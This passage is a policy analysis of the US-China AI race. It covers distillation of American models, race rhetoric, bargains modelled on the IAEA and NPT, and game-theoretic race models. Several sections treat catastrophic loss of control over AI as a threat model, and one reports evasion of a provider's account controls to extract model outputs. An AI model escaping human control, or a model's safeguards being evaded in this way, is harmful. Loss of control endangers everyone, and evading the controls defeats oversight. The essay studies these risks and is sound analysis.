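A state that can't buy a technology may copy it. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that the leader's progress speeds up its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept the method secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

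American officials have since made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the use of proxy accounts to evade detection. In September, three US security agencies said Chinese companies had been extracting capabilities since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). The Chinese government denies the accusations and calls distillation a normal technical and commercial matter. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that Beijing would retaliate against any measures that used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

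Copying raises a safety concern because a company can pick up a model's abilities from its answers without learning how the original developers tested it or what faults they found. Katzke and Futerman see a worse problem for the leader. If spies can steal its work, the lead won't last, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. On this reasoning, the better security that Parrack expects from a slower pace would protect the lead from theft but increase the rival's incentive to attack.

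It is less clear that exclusion causes the copying. Copying takes few resources, and companies copy rivals that exclude nobody. OpenAI built its business on an architecture that Google had published, and Meta reportedly assigned engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made r1. A shortage of chips does make distillation more attractive, since learning from a finished model takes less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Lifting the controls would probably reduce the copying but not end it. Arbel and Tokson also admit that some leads don't spread to rivals. The leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process behind ASML's machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can download, and chip controls target this kind of lead.

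The prediction of secrecy has mostly been wrong so far. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and Global Times claims these models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. Rendall and his colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

### Race talk at home

Arbel and Tokson worry most about how the idea of a race affects safety in the United States. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, and his AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to innovation. Lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems, saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson add that a race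 gives companies an excuse to neglect safety, whether or not they feel pressure from China.

This is the best documented of the critics' arguments, but it shows only that officials cite China as a reason, not that China is the cause. An administration that dislikes regulation might have repealed the same rules anyway. Supporters of a lead can also answer that a bigger gap would remove that excuse, and that Amodei uses the American lead to argue for stricter rules.

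Events in September 2026 don't support the hope that a lead removes the excuse to hurry. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls to slow AI development. ABC News reported him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A politician who thinks this way can use a lead of any size to justify hurrying, since even a large one can be cited as proof that hurrying works.

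### If control fails whoever leads

Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race, because both sides lose if either one builds AI it cannot control. He thinks developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to learning how to control it. Such a system could do essentially any mental task at least as well as a person. He would allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, but hold back general systems until their makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Each country would adopt such rules for its own protection.

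Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage requires AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. Sudden progress would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, so a lead that gives a greater military advantage is also more dangerous to use. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

A lead can still be worth having if the extra time makes the leader's system safer, but the excluded state's system arrives later and carries its own risk. Suppose each side has a 30% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, independently of the other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If a lead lets the leader cut its own risk to 20%, the total falls to 44%. If the leader also shares its methods and the excluded state's risk falls to 20%, the total is 36%. But if exclusion makes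 the excluded state more reckless and raises its risk to 40%, the total is 52%, slightly worse than with no lead. These figures assume that the leader cannot use its own AI to contain the excluded state's, though some supporters of a lead hope it can.

Tegmark objected to a strategy of "scaling quickly", and Amodei has since changed his mind about the speed. A coalition that withholds chips and also limits its own pace meets part of Tegmark's objection, but not the part about how China reacts to being denied chips. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether loss of control is worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule, which a commenter on Tegmark's essay thought was the crux. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese-led autocracy may accept a fairly high risk of losing control to prevent it, while Tegmark thinks the nationality of the company that loses control makes no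 difference.

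## The case for a limited gap with shared benefits

On a third view, the leading side can use its lead to bargain. It keeps its most dangerous capability but shares other things the excluded state wants, such as older technology, safety methods or part of the economic gains. In return, the excluded state accepts the gap and stops pursuing that capability.

The idea dates from the first years of the nuclear age. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the years 1944 to 1951, describes the efforts of scientists and officials who wanted to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy while sharing its benefits widely. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

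Amodei made a recent version of this offer in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposing to share the benefits of AI with countries that support his coalition. He compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, and he hoped that even adversaries would eventually prefer the benefits to competing. China makes offers too. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

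A problem with all such offers is that the excluded state has to trust the leader to keep delivering even when the gap has grown so wide that the leader could break its promise without harm to itself.

### Two players, a prize and shared accidents

*The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), analyses this problem with a mathematical model. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it for weapons.

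The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of knowledge about ordinary AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One discovery will be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every later period, the state that got there first receives a prize and the other incurs a penalty. At the end of each period, whichever state is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge.

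Ordinary knowledge is valuable too. The two states split the benefit of what both know, and each keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery produces 0.9 per period. The leader gets all of that while it keeps the discovery to itself, but only half after sharing it, so it loses 0.45 in every period from then on. The example discounts payoffs by 5% per period, which makes the total loss about 9.

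If neither state bases its choices on what the other did earlier, they race. They can instead strike a bargain in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader fails to share a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends permanently and the race begins. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing its own research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

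The bargain addresses racing better than it addresses safety. The laggard stops racing, but the leader continues at full speed. In the model, hurrying does not change a state's chance of an accident, so the safety gain comes from having one research programme instead of two and from the laggard adopting technology the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager also expect less pressure to cut corners, but they do not model it.

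### Why money fails and knowledge can hold

Paying the laggard to stay out would be simpler, but it could take one large sum and keep racing. Regular payments break down more slowly. Suppose the laggard would give up without any payment once it was five discoveries behind, so the leader would stop paying at that point. When the laggard is four behind, it can see that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and doesn't pay at four either, and the same reasoning rules out payments at three, two and one.

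When the leader shares knowledge with the laggard, the gap does not grow. The laggard is as able to resume racing in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Paying the laggard money can work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last a long time, and for some parameter values in the model only money works. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

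Most offers to share the benefits of AI resemble financial aid more than transfers of knowledge. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, for example through an online service. Cheap access to a model, or to medicines that AI helped design, does little to help a country build its own models. The supplier's government can also cut off that access, as Washington did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask instead for chips or technical know-how, which the coalition least wants to give.

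The leader also needs to be able to withhold the benefits it offers. Stafford and Trager point out that limiting the spread of a technology preserves its value in a bargain, so chip controls could be part of this strategy. Distillation weakens the strategy because Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models already get some of the benefits without promising any restraint.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

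Under some conditions, a deal becomes easier the further the laggard falls behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary AI brings little benefit, a distant laggard drops out even without a deal. If accidents do enough harm, the leader will share with even a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting.

But if ordinary AI is profitable enough, the laggard keeps researching even when it has almost no chance of winning the prize. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. A bargain is then possible only when the gap is intermediate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

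In their example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, and each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. The table adds the laggard's chance of winning if both sides race to the end, calculated from those rates.

| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Does the laggard prefer the bargain? | Does the leader? |
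|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1% | Yes | No |

A leader that loses the race is 5 worse off per period than if it had won, or about 100 in total. When the laggard is one or two discoveries behind, the risk of that loss makes it worth giving up 9 to share a discovery. When the laggard is three behind, the leader would rather keep the discovery and risk a race.

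If the loser gives up only 1 per period, the difference between winning and losing falls to about 40. No deal is then possible at any gap, because the leader would always refuse to share, even though the laggard would always accept. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible by giving the leader more to fear from a race.

Stafford and Trager find that a middle range of workable gaps is sure to exist if the stakes are high enough, discoveries come often enough, each discovery is unlikely enough to be the breakthrough, and the benefits of ordinary AI are moderate. They reached this result partly by computing examples, so it is not a general proof. If ordinary AI is too profitable, no gap works.

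AI probably does not meet these conditions in late 2026. The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hope to earn it back from ordinary uses. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which would leave little time for a deal that depends on a distant breakthrough. The model also does not convert discoveries into months, so it cannot show whether the right gap is six months or twenty-four.

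A deal can survive the risk of cheating even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. This is possible when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are frequent, because secret research then harms the laggard more than it helps. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing new to give, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was cheating.

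### The bargain of 1968

Stafford and Trager test the idea on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that many more countries could soon have the bomb. About 40 countries have been capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, and Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the treaty.

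The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that would have to forgo them, including allies of both superpowers, objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Some objectors mattered a great deal because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers therefore changed the text. Article III requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic or technological development, and Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers also agreed to work towards giving up their own weapons, but set no date.

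Non-nuclear members received technical help with reactors and other civilian uses, and later more advice on preventing accidents and guarding nuclear fuel. The treaty still divided its members into two classes, recognising as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Indian officials called this nuclear apartheid. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which removed the deadline at which non-nuclear members could have asked for better terms.

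India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them, though it has never said so. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It made and carried out the threat that the model relies on to make the leader keep its commitments.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this record. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most states accepted because they were not too close. India and Israel, which both had advanced programmes by 1968, fit this account. Pakistan does not, since it was still years from a bomb and stayed out largely because India did. Fear of a hostile neighbour explains all three refusals at least as well as distance from the technology does.

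Security also explains why many states accepted not having nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany could do without them because the United States had promised to defend them, and nobody is offering China similar protection. Ukraine shows the danger of relying on promises alone. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it had never fully controlled, in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

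The superpowers agreed to equal limits with each other rather than to this kind of bargain. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, allowed each side about 6,000 deployed warheads. China today resembles the Soviet Union more than it resembles most of the countries that accepted non-nuclear status under the NPT, so the NPT is better evidence that a coalition can strike such a deal with smaller states than that it could strike one with China.

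### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Sharing can also give the laggard the means to build what it has promised not to build. In a 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

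The same year, Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, looked more narrowly at help with designing a bomb or producing the enriched uranium or plutonium for one. He too found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But his finding doesn't show that an ordinary power reactor has the same effect, and a sharing bargain could leave out the kinds of help he studied.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors. Stafford and Trager also note that Fuhrmann himself found NPT members less likely to start a weapons programme, so membership may have offset some of the harm from the help. Still, *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" about whether the regime around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

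Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite as a critic, disputes that the NPT was really a trade. He argues that the United States did not commit itself in 1968 to helping the countries that gave up the bomb, and it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers became stricter after India's test, helping only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some to join. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, which got access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons.

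Harmless and harmful uses would be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. A method that makes an AI model better at finding faults in its owner's software also makes it better at attacking other people's software, and there is no comparable material that inspectors could control to allow one use and prevent the other. Methods of little military value, such as tests for whether a model deceives its users, would be the easiest to share, but sharing them may not be enough to persuade China to stop racing.

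### Whether talks go best from far ahead

Anthropic believes safety talks with China go best when the American lead is large, and it says democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states.

The model supports this in part. A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to make a deal, as Anthropic expects, but it also makes the leader less willing. If ordinary AI is profitable, the leader prefers no deal once the gap is wide enough. Anthropic's claim could still hold if the US government fears a Chinese accident enough to share technology with a rival it has already beaten. Anthropic may be that worried, but the decision belongs to the government.

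Amodei's pacing plan asked for China's cooperation while denying it chips, and Beijing rejected it. This fits the model, in which a laggard within reach of the leader does not hold back without getting something in return. The rejection is still consistent with concern about the risks. The Associated Press reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

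Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that Trump had said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the attitude the model predicts in a leader that feels safely ahead.

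Chinese commentators, however, believed that Washington had asked for an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported in July. They had an obvious interest in saying so. But if they were right, the United States sought talks because its lead was shrinking, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's claim would suggest.

Before the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A more cautious Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, has Xi calling for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to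 remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump told the leaders' summit there that he opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent argued that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and that the military agreement was unrelated to competition.

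He may well be right about that, and it limits what these talks can prove. A warning channel is useful to both countries whether the gap is two months or two years, so the agreements don't show whether a larger lead would have produced a better deal. China did not agree to slow its AI development, and the United States did not offer chips or technology in return for restraint. Still, the agreements show that a leader can tighten its controls and get some cooperation on safety, which is more than the harshest critics of exclusion would predict.

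### Evidence that could settle it

The clearest test would be a real offer, such as a US proposal to license a fixed number of older chips each year in exchange for inspections and a limit on the most dangerous kinds of AI research. If China refused while it was close behind but accepted after falling further back, that would support Anthropic's view of the laggard. Stafford and Trager's view of the leader would gain support if the United States lost interest in making such offers as its lead grew. A single refusal would prove little, because domestic politics or a crisis over Taiwan could also cause it.

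Researchers could test the risk of sharing without waiting for a treaty. They could give one team the methods behind a two-year-old model, give a similar team only published papers, and measure how much sooner the first team reproduced a dangerous ability of a current model. Sharing older technology would be fairly safe if the difference were small, but if it were large, Fuhrmann's warning about reactors would apply to AI too.

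The incident channel could provide earlier evidence, although EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Reporting an accident reveals something about a country's systems to its rival, so a government will probably do it only if it expects the same in return. If both sides had to report the same kinds of incident, the leader and the laggard would exchange a small amount of safety knowledge, and either could stop reporting if the other did. Trump and Xi could discuss such a rule when they meet again, which they are due to do at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

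## Whether a state kept behind gives up or gambles

If the coalition and the excluded state cannot agree on a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager describe, the excluded state has to decide alone what to do. It may give up the race or carry on carefully, as supporters of a maintained gap hope, or it may gamble by deploying a system before it knows how to make it safe. The results of several formal models of this choice differ, mostly because their assumptions differ about whether the laggard can still win and whether its mistakes can hurt anyone else.

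### Why a wider gap is safer in the simplest model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

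A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is to lose to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.8 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. That would be worth about 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1, so the laggard would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25, where the laggard gets 0.05 whether it overtakes or not.

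A laggard behind by a gap Δ can draw level with a leader at safety s by choosing safety s − Δ, which is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.2 leaves a 75% chance of disaster, a gap of 0.4 leaves 50%, and a gap of 0.8 leaves none. Anthropic's claim that a large lead lets the leader slow down follows the same logic.

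Lowering enmity can make the leader safer without widening the gap. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise by the winner to give part of the prize to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the loser thinks these donations are 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.44. With a gap of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Without the promise, the gap would have to be 0.36 to make the leader that careful.

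The most capable team always wins in this model, so the laggard's precautions never matter, though a Chinese company that finished second would presumably still release its system. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that the laggard's safety in the same setting is the leader's multiplied by 1 − e, where e is enmity. With enmity at 0.8, the laggard is a fifth as safe as the leader, so even when the gap is wide enough for the leader to be completely safe, the laggard is planning a system with an 80% chance of disaster. The model supports the claim that a lead makes the leader more careful, but it gives little reason to expect the excluded state to build a safe system.

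### When the laggard can still win

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard has a chance of winning and a chance of causing a disaster. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state either deploys the technology or waits. At the end of the period, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level.

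A state cannot deploy a version above its own level, but it can choose a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying at its own level causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying one level below reduces that probability to δ₁. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ₁ for a level 1 version and a lower probability, σ₂, for a level 2 version, in which case the race continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its attempts neither fail nor cause disasters. If both states deploy in the same period, the state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win.

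The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues compared a race in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. The result depends on enmity multiplied by 1 − σ₁, the chance that a level 1 attempt ends the race in victory or disaster.

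| Value of e(1 − σ₁) | What the laggard does | Which is riskier? |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold τ | Deploys at the limit of its knowledge | The gap |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | Waits until it catches up, then deploys a weaker version | The tie |
| 2δ₁ or below | Waits for level 3 | Neither, since both risks are zero |

They proved this for cases where δ₁ is low, δ₀ is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, they used the one with the lowest risk, so two real states could face a higher risk.

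In one of the paper's examples, δ₀ is 0.11 and δ₁ is 0.01. A simplified comparison shows why a laggard might gamble on those terms. Suppose it has time for one attempt and will certainly lose if it waits. Waiting gives it −e. An attempt gives it −1 with probability δ₀, −e if it fails harmlessly, and 0 if it wins. The attempt is better when e(1 − σ₁) exceeds δ₀, where σ₁ is the probability of a harmless failure.

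Suppose an attempt has an 11% chance of disaster, a 3% chance of victory and an 86% chance of changing nothing, so 1 − σ₁ is 0.14. At an enmity of 0.9, enmity times 1 − σ₁ is 0.126, which is above the 0.11 chance of disaster, so the laggard gambles. At an enmity of 0.7, the product is only 0.098, so it holds back.

At an enmity of 0.9, a state would accept an 11% chance of disaster for a 3% chance of winning, because a disaster is only 0.1 worse than the defeat it already expects, while a victory is 0.9 better. The possible victory adds 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.027, to the value of an attempt, and the possible disaster subtracts 0.11 × 0.1, or 0.011.

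This comparison is simplified, because in the full model the leader can also cause a disaster and the laggard may catch up. In this example, the exact threshold τ lies between 0.02 and 0.15, and the model's other rules keep 1 − σ₁ between 0.11 and 0.15. In the simplified comparison, a laggard therefore gambles only if it is a bitter rival, with an enmity of at least about 0.73.

### The capable but frustrated laggard

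In this model, a laggard is most dangerous when its technology gives it some chance of winning now but it has little hope of winning by waiting. If its technology is too weak, it gives up. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and in the example its risk per attempt falls from 11% to 1%.

Chip controls could therefore make an excluded state either more cautious or more reckless. They limit what it can build, which makes a gamble less attractive, but they may also convince it that the coalition means to dominate it, which raises enmity. In the simplified comparison, a rise in enmity from 0.7 to 0.9 turns a cautious laggard into a reckless one. To make it cautious again, the controls would have to reduce 1 − σ₁ from 0.14 to about 0.12. Nobody has measured either effect for China, so this calculation shows only that the two effects can cancel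 out.

Whether the excluded state gambles also depends on whether it expects the gap to close. If waiting gives it some chance of winning safely later, gambling might throw that chance away. At an enmity of 0.9, a chance of about 13% is enough to make it wait.

Controls that leak create another danger. Stafford and colleagues expect that a laggard once too weak to compete will become more reckless as it starts to catch up. This could happen to a state that smuggles or rents enough chips to build a usable system but too few to match the leader. The leader may then take more risk too, deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. That would reduce the safety margin that the gap was supposed to create.

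These results held under several changes to the model, including one in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. When Stafford and colleagues made level 3 as risky as the other levels, a large gap was the most dangerous position for bitter rivals with usable technology, and the safest position otherwise. In a version with three states, one leader with two laggards was safest when enmity or the performance of the basic technology was low, and a three-way tie was safest when both were high. In between, two leaders with one laggard could be safest.

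That last case looks a little like a coalition facing one excluded state, but it doesn't support Pax Silica. The two leaders in the model are rivals, whereas members of a coalition share technology and may not mind much which of them wins.

Stafford and colleagues are cautious about using the model to decide how large a gap should be. In a dangerous case, other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think it may work better to reduce enmity, or to discourage both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

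### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies a case in which sharing the leader's safety methods, as critics of exclusion want, backfires. If a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both the leader and the laggard deploy their most powerful versions when δ₀ is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader also waits unless the laggard catches up. An improvement that reduced δ₀ from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop waiting and deploy their most powerful versions.

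The same thing can happen to the laggard in the earlier comparison. At an enmity of 0.7, it holds back when δ₀ is 11%. If the leader shares a method that lowers δ₀ to 9%, the laggard gambles, and the risk from its attempt rises from zero to 9%. A method that lowered δ₀ to 1% would also lead it to deploy, but at a much lower risk.

A coalition may still have reason to share its safety methods with a bitter rival. When enmity is high, the laggard may already be willing to deploy its riskiest system, and then any safety improvement reduces the danger. Sharing is more likely to backfire between milder rivals, who would otherwise have been careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share a method until it reduces the risk substantially, or focusing on making a less powerful version of the system safe so that states choose it instead.

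It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI in 2026, because companies are already deploying powerful systems. Giving Chinese developers a safety method cannot lead them to release a model they would have released without it.

### Not knowing who is ahead

In both of these models, a laggard that can see the leader's capability knows how far behind it is, whereas real governments have to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which the stronger side does not always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. For example, with a performance lead of 0.2, the leader wins 73% of the time when the paper's measure of decisiveness is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

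One model compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each knows both. A state that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it believes it is. When both capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In one example with high enmity, making capabilities public makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

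Decisiveness can increase as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments had a much clearer idea of what to do, and extra effort was more likely to decide the race. The United States then spent heavily and hid its work. If AI follows the same course, revealing a narrow gap will become more dangerous as transformative systems get closer.

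This complicates the coalition's policy on secrecy. If its lead is large, it has a reason to prove it, so that the excluded state does not race in the false hope of catching up. If the lead is small, proving it could make both sides hurry. American companies keep their most advanced models private, so Beijing may overestimate or underestimate how far behind it is.

A leading state that wrongly believes it is behind can act like a state that is desperate to catch up. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

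Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, which they say began when the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed a small gap. They also cite South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not cause its rivals to race. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Most combinations of gap and secrecy have only one example, and the danger in the missile race came from a larger arsenal rather than from poorly tested weapons.

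In another version of the model, the loser also runs risky tests of its own. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because the loser is usually the weaker and therefore less careful side. Each state also has less reason to take precautions when the other's recklessness can cause a disaster anyway. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions matter equally, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This version is probably closer to AI than one in which the race ends when somebody wins.

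### What the laggard does when the leader slows down

Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down while the coalition keeps its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar situation, in which two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a pausing state that wins has none. In the model, a catastrophe can be several times as bad as a safe victory is good, rather than only about as bad as losing.

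The table uses their formulas for a race in which the loser gets nothing. It shows how bad a catastrophe has to be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before each side will pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost at which the laggard joins a leader that has paused | Cost at which the leader pauses although the laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
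| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 3.9 | Any cost |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Roussel and colleagues call it Subversion when the leader pauses and the laggard races past.

Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the two states are equal, they may both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or both race, with a 15% risk. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%. The gap therefore lowers the risk if the two states would otherwise have raced, but raises it if they would otherwise have trusted each other enough to pause.

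If both states believe that a catastrophe would be more than about 4.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the laggard will join a pause however far behind it is. Convincing its government of the danger would then matter more than the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. But much of their evidence consists of American opinion polls, statements by researchers and new safety institutes in US-allied countries, and it reveals little about what Beijing believes.

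Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. In a strategy they call pacing, a company that is behind always races, while the leader may slow down or stop until its rival catches up. Both then advance at the speed of safety research.

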